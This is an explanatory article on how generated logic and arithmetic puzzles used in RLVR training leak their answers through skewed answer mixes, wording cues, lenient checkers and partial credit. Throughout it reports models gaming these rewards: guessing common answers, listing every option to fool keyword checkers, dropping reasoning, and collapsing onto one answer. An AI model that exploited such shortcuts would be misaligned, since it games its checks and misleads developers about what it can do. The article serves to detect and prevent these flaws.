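# Exploitable regularities and memorization in procedurally generated reasoning tasks

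## How generated puzzles are made, checked and used in training

A procedurally generated reasoning task is a logic, arithmetic or planning puzzle made by a computer program called a generator. The generator builds each puzzle from some difficulty settings and a random seed, a number that fixes all of the program's random choices. A different seed usually gives a different puzzle. A second program, the checker (usually called a verifier in research papers), scores answers. Together the two programs can produce almost any number of puzzles and score the answers at very little cost, and AI developers use them to test and train language models.

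Models sometimes score well on puzzles by using shortcuts, which are methods that skip the reasoning the score is meant to measure. Researchers call it reward hacking when training raises a model's score while its real performance on the task stays low or falls. The sources of these shortcuts depend on how the puzzles are built, as a small example shows.

### One puzzle from seed to score

In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, each person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the solver has to work out who is which from their statements. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) built a generator for these puzzles with three settings: the number of people, the maximum width of a statement (how many parts it may join) and its maximum depth (how far the parts may nest inside one another). The generator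 draws one statement for each person in turn, choosing each kind of statement with equal probability. In the simplest kind, the speaker claims that somebody is lying or telling the truth. Compound kinds combine simpler statements with "not", "and", "or", "if" or "if and only if". The generator redraws statements that are invalid or uninteresting, such as a person claiming to be a liar.

Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Gym*, print a two-person puzzle in the same notation, with width and depth both limited to 2. Its bare structure is this:

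- Person 0: `('lying', 1)`
- Person 1: `('or', ('telling-truth', 0), ('telling-truth', 1))`

Person 0 asserts that person 1 lies. Person 1 asserts that at least one of the two tells the truth.

A template then puts the structure into words without changing its logic. Here it names the two people Zoey and Riley and turns knights and knaves into sages and fools. Zoey comments that Riley is a fool, and Riley replies that Zoey is a sage or Riley is a sage. The template also adds the story about the island and instructions for laying out the answer.

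Next comes the stored answer, the solution that the generator keeps with the puzzle for marking. Xie and colleagues compute it with a solver that simply tries every assignment of roles. Two people allow four assignments:

| Zoey | Riley | Zoey's statement | Riley's statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sage | sage | false | true | impossible: Zoey, a sage, would be lying |
| sage | fool | true | true | impossible: Riley, a fool, would be telling the truth |
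| fool | sage | false | true | consistent |
| fool | fool | true | false | impossible: Zoey, a fool, would be telling the truth |

Zoey is therefore a fool and Riley is a sage. The generator of Xie and colleagues keeps only puzzles with exactly one solution, so it would have discarded this one if two rows, or none, had been consistent. From 100,000 random draws, they estimate that only about 30% of eight-person puzzles have a unique solution.

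Some generators don't need a solver because they start from the answer and build the puzzle from it. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) is a suite of 400 puzzle environments. Its Sudoku generator starts from a complete grid and blanks out cells, and an integration task starts from a function and gives the model its derivative.

The last part is the checker. For knights and knaves, Xie and colleagues search the model's conclusion for keywords and give credit only if it has every person's role right. *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026) puts this kind of marking into a formula:

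V(x, a) = 1 if a ≡ S(x_state), and 0 otherwise

Here a is the model's answer, x_state is the structure behind the puzzle's wording, S is the solver, and ≡ means "equal, ignoring differences in formatting". The formula doesn't include the model's reasoning, so a correct guess gets the same score as an answer reached by careful deduction.

Comparing a model's output with one stored answer is fair only if the puzzle has one right answer. A Sudoku grid with enough blank cells may have many valid completions, so the Sudoku checker of Zeng and colleagues tests whether the output obeys the rules of the game rather than whether it matches the grid that the generator started from.

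### Reasoning Gym and its two claims

Reasoning Gym is a public library of over 100 such tasks, each with its own generator and checker. It appeared in May 2025, and Stojanovski and colleagues published it at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, the same year. Its subjects include algebra, arithmetic, geometry, graphs, logic and common games. The library's documentation, also titled *Reasoning Gym*, opens with a task that asks how many legs one sea slug and one deer have in total (four). A user specifies a task, a seed and a number of puzzles, and the library returns a record for each puzzle with the question, the stored answer and details of how it was constructed. Another call scores a model's response against that record.

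The library follows three design principles. *Algorithmic verifiability* means that a program can mark every task without human judgment. *Large solution spaces* means that a task should have very many possible solutions, so that a model does better by learning general strategies than by overfitting. *Parametric difficulty control* means that a user can make puzzles harder by changing numeric settings. For instance, an easy sum has two to six terms of up to four digits, and a hard one has five to eight terms of four to six digits.

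Stojanovski and colleagues write that procedural generation "eliminates memorization concerns" because no two generated instances are identical. They also claim that large solution spaces mitigate reward hacking.

Both claims hold only for some settings. A model cannot have memorized the answer to a puzzle that is really new, but a generator with few possible puzzles will soon repeat itself. Xie and colleagues count roughly 10²⁴ different puzzles in the eight-person version of knights and knaves, while the two-person version has so few that they cut its training set from 1,000 puzzles to 200. Generating new puzzles also doesn't stop a model from memorizing the ones it has trained on, and Xie and colleagues found that their models memorized many of those. Nobody fills in a Sudoku grid correctly by luck, but other tasks have only a few possible answers. The puzzle about Zoey and Riley has four,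 and another of the library's tasks, about which objects switch on a detector, has three: "on", "off" and "undetermined".

The first principle also needs a qualification, because a program that can mark a task may still be incorrect. *Reasoning Core* (Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler, 2026) reports confirmed material defects in 13 of 105 Reasoning Gym tasks.

### Training on the checker's score

A language model writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from probabilities that its parameters determine, so it may give different outputs to the same question. Reinforcement learning uses this variation by sampling some outputs, scoring them, and adjusting the parameters to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. The score is called the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each output to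 determine the reward, whereas other methods rely on human preferences. A rollout is one complete output that the model produces for a puzzle during training.

RLVR is a routine stage in building large models, and generated puzzles are part of it. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes how NVIDIA applied it to a model with 120 billion parameters. NVIDIA's *Multi-Environment RLVR (Stages 1.1–1.3)* reports that this training covered 21 environments at once, with Reasoning Gym tasks among the data, and that each step used 256 prompts with 16 rollouts each, for a total of 4,096. Training for the successor models, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), again uses 16 rollouts per sample and sends the outputs from each environment to that environment's own verifier or reward model.

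The reason for sampling several rollouts of one puzzle is that the usual algorithms grade on a curve. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the most common of them, a rollout counts as good or bad only by comparison with the other rollouts of the same puzzle. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, give the formula for this comparison, the group-relative advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / (std + ε)

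Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, the mean and standard deviation are computed over the whole group's rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Each update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage, with a cap on how far one update can go.

Suppose the model answers the puzzle about Zoey and Riley eight times, and the checker gives two rollouts a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Ignoring ε, each rewarded rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each of the others gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. Some versions of the method, including the one in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026), divide by n − 1 instead of n when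 computing the standard deviation, which changes the advantages to +1.62 and −0.54.

If only one of the eight rollouts earns the reward, its advantage rises to about +2.65. Training therefore reinforces rare successes most strongly, whether they come from a trick or from good reasoning.

If all eight rollouts get the same reward, every r_i equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the puzzle. This happens whether the shared reward is 0 or 1, and whether or not the checker was right to give it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that such a group contributes nothing, however many of its rollouts were wrong. Developers therefore try to avoid these groups. NVIDIA filtered out prompts that its model already answered correctly every time, and Zeng and colleagues discard any prompt whose rollouts all score the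 same and draw others until the batch is full.

The probability that a group of N rollouts has mixed rewards, and so provides a training signal, depends on the chance p that a single rollout earns the reward. Plyusov and colleagues give this probability as 1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N. With eight rollouts, it is about 90% when p = 0.25 and below 8% when p = 0.01.

### When the checker is wrong

The advantage formula uses only rewards, so the checker's mistakes directly affect training. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem by comparing the actual checker with a hypothetical perfect one. The actual checker's score is the training reward, or proxy reward, which training pushes up. The true reward is the score that a perfect checker of the intended task would give. A false positive is a wrong output that the actual checker accepts, and a false negative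 is a right output that it rejects.

The puzzle about Zoey and Riley illustrates all four. A badly written checker might search the output for the exact sentence "Zoey is a fool, and Riley is a sage." Suppose one rollout in a group of eight lists all four possible answers. The checker finds the sentence and accepts the output, which is a false positive because the rollout does not commit to an answer. A second rollout solves the puzzle and concludes that Riley is a sage and Zoey is a fool. The checker rejects it because the order is different, which is a false negative. A third rollout is correct and accepted, and the other five are wrong and rejected. The average training reward is 2/8, and so is the average true reward, since two rollouts solved the puzzle. Although the averages match, the rollout that listed every answer gets an advantage of +1.73, while the correct solution that the checker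 rejected gets −0.58.

A false positive does this damage only if it appears among the rollouts, because training can't reinforce an output the model never writes. An exploitable false positive is one that the model triggers often enough for training to reinforce it. For example, on a puzzle the model cannot solve, a trick that appears in 1% of rollouts will appear in about 8% of groups of eight. When only one rollout in a group uses the trick, that rollout receives the advantage of +2.65.

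The two rewards can also diverge when the checker makes no mistake. In their training runs, Stojanovski and colleagues gave a reward of 1.0 for a correct answer and a further 0.2 for correct formatting, and they attribute part of the steep early rise in reward to the model learning the format. A small bonus like this can have more effect than its size suggests. If only two of eight wrong outputs earn the 0.2, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale, and those two each get +1.73, the same as a correct answer in the earlier example. This is harmless as long as correct answers also appear, but it means that a rising reward curve alone is weak evidence of better reasoning.

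### Where leaks enter

Sileo and colleagues audited several puzzle collections and concluded that generation, wording, stored answers and scoring must all stay consistent with one another. A leak can occur at any of these points or in the model.

A generator that picks its statements evenly does not necessarily produce each answer equally often, especially after a filter has rejected most of the draws, and a model can score higher by learning which answer is most common. A model can also exploit the wording if certain phrases or sentence patterns tend to go with certain answers. The stored answer may be wrong, either because the solver has a bug or because the template's English means something different from the structure behind it. For example, the solver treats Riley's "or" as allowing both halves to be true, but a reader might not. Both readings give the same answer in this puzzle, but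 not in some others. The checker can also accept wrong outputs and reject right ones. Finally, the model may have seen the same puzzle or a very similar one before and give the answer from memory.

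## Skewed answers and what blind guessing earns

A task's blind baseline is the score of a rule that ignores the puzzle's logic. The simplest such rule always gives the most common answer, so under all-or-nothing marking its score is that answer's share of the puzzles. If 70% of a generator's yes/no puzzles have the answer "yes", the blind baseline is 70%, and a model that scores 72% may have learned almost nothing about the puzzles.

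Entropy is a second measure, which takes in all the answers instead of only the commonest:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Here p_i is the share of puzzles that have answer i, and the result is in bits. An evenly split yes/no task has an entropy of 1 bit, a 70/30 split has 0.88, and a task with 1,000 equally common answers has about 10. Tasks with the same blind baseline can have very different entropies. Suppose half of a task's answers are "0" and the rest are spread evenly over 100 other numbers. Always answering "0" scores 50%, the same as always answering "yes" on an evenly split yes/no task, but the entropy is 4.3 bits. It is higher because ruling out "0" still leaves 100 possible answers instead of one.

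Sileo and colleagues list a dominant answer and low entropy as warning signs in their checklist for people who write generators. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "guessing vulnerability" for tasks that a model can pass by random or semi-informed guessing. Its examples include small answer spaces and prompts that unintentionally narrow the plausible answers.

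### How skew arises

Sometimes the subject matter itself skews the answers. One of Reasoning Gym's calendar questions asks whether a year is a leap year. The Gregorian calendar has 97 leap years in every 400, so if a generator draws years evenly, "no" is right about 76% of the time. Computed quantities also tend to bunch. The longest increasing subsequence of a list is the longest series of numbers one can pick out, keeping their order, so that each is larger than the one before. For five different numbers, its length can be anything from 1 to 5, but it is 3 in 61 of the 120 possible orders. Always answering "3" is therefore right 51% of the time.

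Difficulty settings can also shift the balance. In the library's shortest-path task, the model has to find a path through a grid, or answer "infeasible" if there is none. Stojanovski and colleagues set the default probability of a blocked cell to 0.4. If a generator blocks each cell independently, a starting cell away from the edge has all four neighbours blocked with probability 0.4⁴, or 2.6%. Raising the setting to 0.7 increases this to 24%, and longer walls can also cut off a path. A developer who adds obstacles to make the mazes harder may therefore make "infeasible" a much better guess.

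The least obvious cause is the discarding of puzzles. Consider a small knights-and-knaves generator with two people, A and B, in which each person makes one of six statements:

- The other person is a knight.
- The other person is a knave.
- We are both knights.
- We are both knaves.
- At least one of us is a knight.
- At least one of us is a knave.

The table shows how many of the 36 possible puzzles each assignment of roles fits, and how many have that assignment as their only solution.

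| A | B | Puzzles it fits | Puzzles with this as the only solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| knight | knight | 9 | 0 |
| knight | knave | 9 | 7 |
| knave | knight | 9 | 7 |
| knave | knave | 9 | 0 |

The statements favour no assignment. But whenever two of them allow both people to be knights, they also allow both to be knaves, so neither of those assignments is ever the only solution. A generator that keeps only puzzles with a unique solution keeps 14 of the 36, and all of them have one knight and one knave. The blind baseline is therefore 50%, although four possible answers would suggest 25%. Larger sets of statements give different figures, and the only safe way to find them is to count the answers after all filtering.

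### Random satisfiability puzzles

A satisfiability puzzle asks whether there is any way to set some variables to true or false that makes a formula true. In the version called 3-SAT, the formula is a list of clauses that must all hold, and each clause joins three literals (variables or their negations) with "or". For example, the formula

(x₁ or x₂ or not x₃) and (not x₁ or x₃ or x₄)

is satisfiable, because setting x₂ and x₄ to true makes both clauses true. A random generator fixes the number of variables, N, and draws L clauses. The ratio α = L/N is the clause density.

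Each clause rules out one in eight of the possible assignments, namely those that make all three of its literals false. A given assignment therefore satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8. Since there are 2^N assignments, the average number of solutions is

2^N × (7/8)^L

With 75 variables, the average number of solutions per formula is about 23 million at a density of 3.5 and about 0.045 at a density of 5.5, so at most about 4.5% of formulas at the higher density can have a solution. The average stays above one until a density of about 5.2 because a few formulas have enormous numbers of solutions, but most formulas become unsatisfiable well before that. Large formulas switch from almost always satisfiable to almost never satisfiable at a density of about 4.26, a figure that *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) cites from earlier research. The change is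 more gradual in small formulas.

A single setting therefore determines which blind answer is right most often. Mixing densities does not fix this. If half the formulas have a density of 3.5 and half have 5.5, the answers split almost evenly and their entropy is close to 1 bit, but a model can still get nearly every puzzle right by counting the clauses. It is therefore worth calculating the blind baseline separately for each difficulty setting.

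Zhang and colleagues tested language models on formulas with 75 variables. They generated 320 formulas at each of five densities from 3.5 to 5.5 and found the right answers with MiniSat, a conventional solver. At the lowest density, where all the formulas were satisfiable, most models scored at or near 100%. At densities of 5.0 and above, most models' accuracy fell towards zero. Most of the models were answering "satisfiable" at every density. Greater difficulty cannot explain the drop, at least by the standards of a conventional solver, for which formulas are hardest near a density of 4.26 and easier beyond it.

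OpenAI's GPT-5 and o1 were the exceptions. GPT-5 answered "satisfiable" less often as the density rose, though its answers changed much more gradually than the correct ones. The o1 model leaned towards "unsatisfiable", which may explain some of its success at high densities as well as its weaker score at a density of 3.5.

### Matched pairs

To separate reasoning from bias, Zhang and colleagues needed formulas whose density would not help in guessing the answer. They generated 70 unsatisfiable formulas for each of several values of N, at densities from 3.5 to 4.0, where such formulas are rare. They then made a satisfiable partner for each one by reversing one literal, replacing one literal with a different variable or deleting one clause, and used MiniSat to confirm that the partner was satisfiable. The two formulas in each pair differ in density by at most 1/N.

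They scored the models by the Accurate Differentiation Rate (ADR), the share of pairs in which a model gets both formulas right. A model that always answers "satisfiable" gets 50% accuracy on these pairs but an ADR of zero. Tossing a coin for each formula also gives 50% accuracy, with an ADR of 25%.

The models did well with 5 or 10 variables. From 25 variables upwards, every model except GPT-5 had an accuracy of around 50% and often an ADR below 20%, which is worse than a coin would score. When accuracy is exactly 50%, a model gets both formulas right as often as it gets both wrong. An ADR below 20% then means that the model gave the same verdict twice in more than 60% of pairs, whereas a coin would do so in 50%. This is what one would expect from a model biased towards one answer. GPT-5 reached an ADR of 79% with 25 variables. Its ADR was 35% in an extra run with 50 variables, but only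 about a fifth of its attempts finished before timing out, so that figure is weak evidence.

The bias also appeared in 2-SAT, an easier kind of puzzle in which each clause has only two literals and fast algorithms can solve even large formulas. GPT-5 did well on pairs with up to 50 variables, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got almost no complete pairs right beyond 10 variables and again tended to answer "satisfiable". These models are no longer current, so the scores matter less now than the method.

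ADR is lower than accuracy for almost any model that makes mistakes. If a model is right on a share r_S of the satisfiable formulas and r_U of the unsatisfiable ones, and its errors on the two formulas in a pair are independent, its ADR is r_S × r_U. Zhang and colleagues also gave GPT-5 pairs of graph-colouring puzzles, on which it had an accuracy of 77% and an ADR of 60%. Their figures imply that it was right on about 76% of one kind of puzzle and 78% of the other, so independent errors would give an ADR of 0.76 × 0.78, or about 59%. Such errors would produce about the same gap even if the model favoured neither answer, although Zhang and colleagues take the gap as further evidence that ordinary measures overstate reasoning.

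### What training does with a skew

Suppose that 70% of stored answers are "yes", and that a model ignores the puzzle and says "yes" with probability q. Its expected reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), which simplifies to 0.3 + 0.4q. Training changes q through the log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), and a small change in the log-odds changes q by q(1 − q) times as much. The expected push on the log-odds is therefore proportional to

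(2 × 0.7 − 1) q(1 − q) = 0.4 q(1 − q)

This push is 0.1 when q is 0.5, 0.036 when q is 0.9 and 0.004 when q is 0.99. It weakens but stays positive until the model always answers "yes", so it does not stop at q = 0.7, where the model's answers would have the same mix as the stored ones. A skew of 51% leads to the same result, but much more slowly.

GRPO speeds up the last part of this process because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is small when nearly all the rollouts agree. At q = 0.99, the push is about 0.01 with groups of eight rollouts and approaches 0.04 in very large groups.

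A model that works on the puzzles and gets 60% right scores lower than one that always answers "yes" and gets 70%. If these were the only two methods available, training would favour guessing. However, a model can combine them. Suppose it gets 60% by solving 20% of the puzzles and tossing a coin on the rest. If it keeps solving those and answers "yes" to the others, its score rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76%, assuming both sets have the same mix of answers. That beats always answering "yes", so the reward favours keeping the reasoning the model already has. But the model gains these 16 points without reasoning any better.

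Whether training moves a model beyond guessing may depend on how the model behaves at the start. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) analyses a simplified model that picks one of two operations at each step. Picking the right operation always earns the reward, but consistently picking the wrong one still earns it half the time. In this setup, training strengthens the right choice if the model initially makes it often enough, and otherwise shifts the model towards the wrong one.

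*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a model that collapsed onto one answer. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, without stored answers, rewarding each rollout for agreeing with the majority of the model's own rollouts. By the last 50 steps, almost every answer was "1". The average reward had risen from 1.354 to 1.996, while accuracy had fallen from 44.0% to 2.4%, the share of problems whose correct answer was 1. This setup favors a constant answer more than a skewed generator does, because identical rollouts always agree and so always earn the reward. If 70% of a generator's puzzles had the same answer, always giving that answer would fail on the other 30%, and a model that reasoned well enough could do better.

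In other experiments that rewarded only answers matching the stored one, models also dropped reasoning steps. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025), researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on longest-increasing-subsequence problems. After a few updates, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only short final answers. Its majority-vote accuracy on the answer improved, but it still did poorly when the researchers checked the subsequence itself. On a scheduling task, training improved both measures. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) reports that models with 3 billion parameters learned to skip a necessary step in probability calculations and often predicted the answer without calculating anything. Guessable answers could explain both results, especially the first, because subsequence lengths cluster so strongly. The models may also have reasoned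 too poorly for the written steps to help, in which case dropping them would have done little harm.

### Lucky hits

Guessing can earn rewards even when every answer is equally common. If there are k equally likely answers and the model guesses evenly among them, the chance of at least one correct guess in eight rollouts is

1 − (1 − 1/k)⁸

The table also gives the chances for 16 rollouts, the number NVIDIA used in the training runs described earlier.

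| Possible answers (k) | At least one hit in 8 | At least one hit in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | more than 99.9% |
| 4 | 90% | 99% |
| 10 | 57% | 81% |
| 100 | 8% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 1.6% |

On a puzzle with ten possible answers where the model can only guess, more than half of all groups of eight rollouts will contain a correct answer. If only one rollout is correct, GRPO strongly reinforces all of its text, including any faulty reasoning before the guess. Discarding groups in which every rollout failed doesn't remove these groups, because they contain a correct answer. Developers would need a filter that removes guessable puzzles.

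When all answers are equally common, rewarding blind guesses does different damage than it does under a skew. No constant answer does better than another, so over many puzzles the pushes towards each answer cancel out, leaving noise and a steady preference for giving some answer over none. A guess among ten answers earns 0.1 on average, while "I can't solve this" earns nothing. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) makes a similar argument about science benchmarks, where models sometimes try out candidate answers and check them instead of deriving one. It conjectures that training on final answers encourages this, because guessing and checking always scores better than giving up, and says that a controlled training experiment would be the natural way to test the idea.

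### Credit for being close

A long list of possible answers protects against guessing only if the checker demands the exact one. Imagine a task whose answers are spread evenly from 1 to 100. With exact marking, any constant guess earns 1%. Now suppose the checker gives partial credit for a guess g when the right answer is a:

score = 1 − |a − g|/100

The average distance between 50 and the right answer is 25, so a model that always answers "50" scores 0.75. A model that solves 20% of the puzzles exactly and gives random numbers for the rest scores only about 0.73. The blind baseline for tasks with partial credit therefore has to be the best average score that any constant output can get, which can be far higher than how often the most common answer is correct.

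Developers use partial credit because it ranks wrong rollouts, which lets a model learn from puzzles it cannot yet solve. In this example, rollouts near the middle of the range will usually rank highest, and GRPO will reinforce them even if the gaps in reward are small.

Grid tasks have the same weakness. In the Game of Life, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Reasoning Gym's easy setting uses a 10-by-10 board with a fill setting of 0.1 and asks for the board after one step. If each cell has a 10% chance of starting alive, about 5% of cells will be alive after that step. A checker that gave credit for each correct cell would give an empty board a score of about 95%.

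Stojanovski and colleagues use the score from Reasoning Gym's scoring function directly as the training reward, so any partial credit that a task's checker awards also affects training. Sileo and colleagues found such partial credit in the library's `boxnet` task, in which a model plans how several agents should clear boxes from a grid. The prompt asks for an efficient plan without conflicts, but the reward is only the fraction of boxes cleared. The checker skips invalid actions without penalty, so a model can add speculative moves and get credit for any that happen to clear a box.

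## Wording and structure that give the answer away

A generator's answers can be predictable even when they are balanced. In the satisfiability example above, about half the formulas had a solution, yet counting the clauses was enough to get nearly all of them right. Many other features that a program can detect without solving the puzzle may be correlated with the answer, such as the length of the text, the number of rules, a word like "and", or the template used to write a sentence. A rule that uses such a feature can score far higher than always giving the same answer.

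### One connective

Suppose that Carol, a speaker in a knights-and-knaves puzzle, says "Alice is a knight and Bob is a knave", and that all four combinations of roles for Alice and Bob are equally likely. Carol's statement is true in one combination, so Carol is a knight in one case and a knave in three. Other connectives give other odds:

| Carol joins the two claims with | Cases in which the statement is true | Odds for Carol |
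|---|---|---|
| and | 1 of 4 | 3 to 1 knave |
| or | 3 of 4 | 3 to 1 knight |
| if ... then | 3 of 4 | 3 to 1 knight |
| if and only if | 2 of 4 | even |

The odds are the same whichever roles Carol names. If a generator uses "and" and "or" equally often, its speakers are knights half the time, but a model that answers "knave" for "and" and "knight" for "or" is right 75% of the time. With five such speakers and independent cues, the model would solve the whole puzzle 24% of the time, compared with 3% for random guessing.

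These odds apply before the generator discards puzzles without a unique solution, and the filter can change them. For example, suppose the two-person generator from the previous section has speakers Alice and Bob, and a third speaker, Carol, is added whom neither of them mentions. Every puzzle that survives the filter has one knight and one knave among Alice and Bob, so if Carol says that both are knights, she must be a knave. Averaged over the roles Carol might name, "and" still gives odds of 3 to 1 that she is a knave, and "if and only if" still gives even odds. But a model that also uses the named roles can now identify Carol's role from any "if and only if" statement about Alice and Bob, because "Alice is a knight if and only if Bob is a knight" is always false and "Alice is a knight if and only if Bob is a knave" is always true.

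Real generators mix and nest these connectives, so their odds have to be found by counting. A five-person puzzle in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) shows how the cue can work. Two speakers use "or", and both are knights. A third, Eurydice, says "Victoria is a knight and Victoria is a knave", and is a knave. Guessing knight for "or" and knave for "and" gets all three right. Eurydice's statement contradicts itself, so her answer also follows by a very short deduction. For the two speakers who use "or", the rule gives an answer that is likely but not certain.

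### Why more rules mean more "true" answers

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, argued that cues like these come with logic itself and are not just slips by the people who write generators. Their task, SimpleLogic, gives some facts and rules and asks whether a further statement follows. For example:

- Fact: Alice is proud.
- Rules: If proud, then tidy. If tidy and brave, then loud.

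The answer to "Alice is tidy?" is "true". The answer to "Alice is loud?" is "false", because nothing establishes that Alice is brave, and anything that cannot be proved counts as false. Each puzzle uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150, and their ordinary meanings don't affect the answers. There are up to four rules per adjective, each with one to three conditions. The reasoning depth, roughly the number of inference steps needed, ranges from 0 to 6.

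Adding a rule can create a new proof but can never undo an old one, since all the steps of the old proof are still available. For instance, adding "If tidy, then loud" to the example makes "loud" provable. With the adjectives and facts held fixed, more rules therefore tend to mean more "true" answers. In one of the collections that Zhang, Li and colleagues sampled, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of puzzles with 38 rules and for 92.7% of puzzles with 80. In satisfiability puzzles, more clauses tend to mean fewer "satisfiable" answers, because an extra clause can only remove solutions.

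Extra facts also make "true" more likely. Longer rules make it less likely, because all of a rule's conditions must hold before it applies.

### The same puzzles, sampled in two ways

Zhang, Li and colleagues generated SimpleLogic puzzles by two methods. Rule-Priority (RP) draws the facts, rules and question at random and then works out the answer. Label-Priority (LP) first assigns "true" or "false" to each adjective and then draws facts and rules that agree with the assignment. Both methods cover the whole range of SimpleLogic puzzles and follow the same rules of logic.

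They built 560,000 puzzles by each method and trained BERT, an early language model, to output the answer directly. They also trained it on a mixture of both collections and tested it on LP*, a variant of LP with more alternative proofs. The table gives accuracy in percent at four reasoning depths.

| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP | RP | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
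| RP | LP | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| LP | LP | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| LP | RP | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| RP and LP | RP and LP | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| RP and LP | LP* | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

A model that had learned to follow rules would do about equally well on either collection. Lack of capacity can't explain the failures, because Zhang, Li and colleagues also set BERT's parameters by hand so that it solved every puzzle of up to ten steps. Training instead produced a solution that depended on how the puzzles had been sampled. Rule count predicts "true" in both collections, but the strength of the link at each count differs between them, so a model that has learned the link in one will misjudge puzzles from the other.

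### Removing one feature, and then several

To test this explanation, they built a version of RP in which "true" and "false" were equally common at every rule count up to 80. They balanced the answers by discarding puzzles, so they had to generate 5.6 million to match the original collection's size.

The model trained on ordinary RP scored 95.5% on ordinary depth-6 puzzles but only 88.3% on the balanced ones. Since the balanced puzzles are a selection of ordinary ones, this is good evidence that the model was using rule count. A new model trained on the balanced puzzles did better on LP, scoring 68.1% at depth 6 instead of 57.3%. That is still far below the 99.0% reached by a model trained on LP, so removing the rule-count cue solved only part of the problem.

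Removing several features at once is harder. Suppose a share p of the puzzles with some feature have the commoner answer. Balancing them means keeping all the puzzles with the rarer answer and an equal number of the others, which is a share 2(1 − p) of the total. To end up with the original number, the generator must therefore produce

k = 1 / (2(1 − p))

times as many. Among RP puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8% have the answer "true", and k is about 5.5. If the average rule length must also be close to 2.7 adjectives (counting each fact as a rule of length one), the share rises to 97.5% and k to 20. Fixing the number of rules at 58 as well gives 99.1% and a k of about 56.

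Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that such features are countless, because any of them can be combined into new ones, and that nobody can identify them all or remove them all at once. It is plausible that the features are countless, but the evidence given is examples, not a proof. The calculation of how difficult removal would be applies only to removing features by discarding puzzles.

Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, edited SimpleLogic puzzles into near-copies with the opposite answer. Their original RP collection had equal numbers of "true" and "false" puzzles at each depth, but the answer still correlated with the number of rules (0.28) and with the number of rules whose conclusion was the queried adjective (0.49). Adding the edited copies reduced these correlations to 0.02 and 0.13.

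This makes the 2022 conclusion look too pessimistic about simple, known cues. But Vompa and Tammet warn that a model might learn to distinguish the originals from the copies and keep using the old cue on the originals. They also found that balancing one feature can leave a related one skewed. Earlier work had balanced the unprovable puzzles by the depth of the backward search from the question. In random puzzles, this left too many in which forward reasoning from the facts ran out after a few steps, so shallow puzzles tended to be false.

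### Finding cues with a small classifier

A developer can look for cues by training a small classifier only on surface features, such as each puzzle's word counts and number of rules, and testing it on puzzles held out from training. If the classifier beats the blind baseline by more than chance would explain, the puzzles contain a usable cue. Sileo and colleagues recommend such tests on words, length and formatting in their checklist. They note that their library's automatic checks do not establish resistance to shortcuts, so a developer has to run these tests separately.

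*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) describes a logic-puzzle generator that makes some conclusions unprovable by corrupting one premise. The generator randomizes names, the position of the corrupted premise, the use of negation, and the order of premises and options, all of which could otherwise be clues to the answer.

In *PetriBench*, Koussios, Jäger and colleagues (2026) apply the test to puzzles about Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules. A typical question is whether the system can reach a state where nothing can move. For each of six question types, they fitted a linear model to counts of places, tokens and connections. Accuracy on held-out puzzles ranged from 4.8 points below the trivial baseline to 4.0 points above it. With about 600 puzzles for each yes/no question type, chance alone could produce differences of about 4 points,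 so the result suggests that simple counts reveal little about the answers. A linear model would miss most cues that depend on combinations of features, such as the matching roles in Carol's "if and only if" statements.

A language model can serve as a more flexible classifier. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, used one this way on questions about images. They hid the images, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the text of four fifths of a benchmark's questions, tested it on the remaining fifth, and rotated the fifths until they had scored every question. On two benchmarks built from templates, the model gained 17.9 and 13.1 points over its own score before training. These gains measure what the model learned from the benchmark, excluding what it already knew. They also trained a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision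 trees) on hand-made features. The forest is less general than the language model, but it runs in seconds and shows which features matter. For questions about an object's size, nearly all its predictive power came from the average size of that kind of object.

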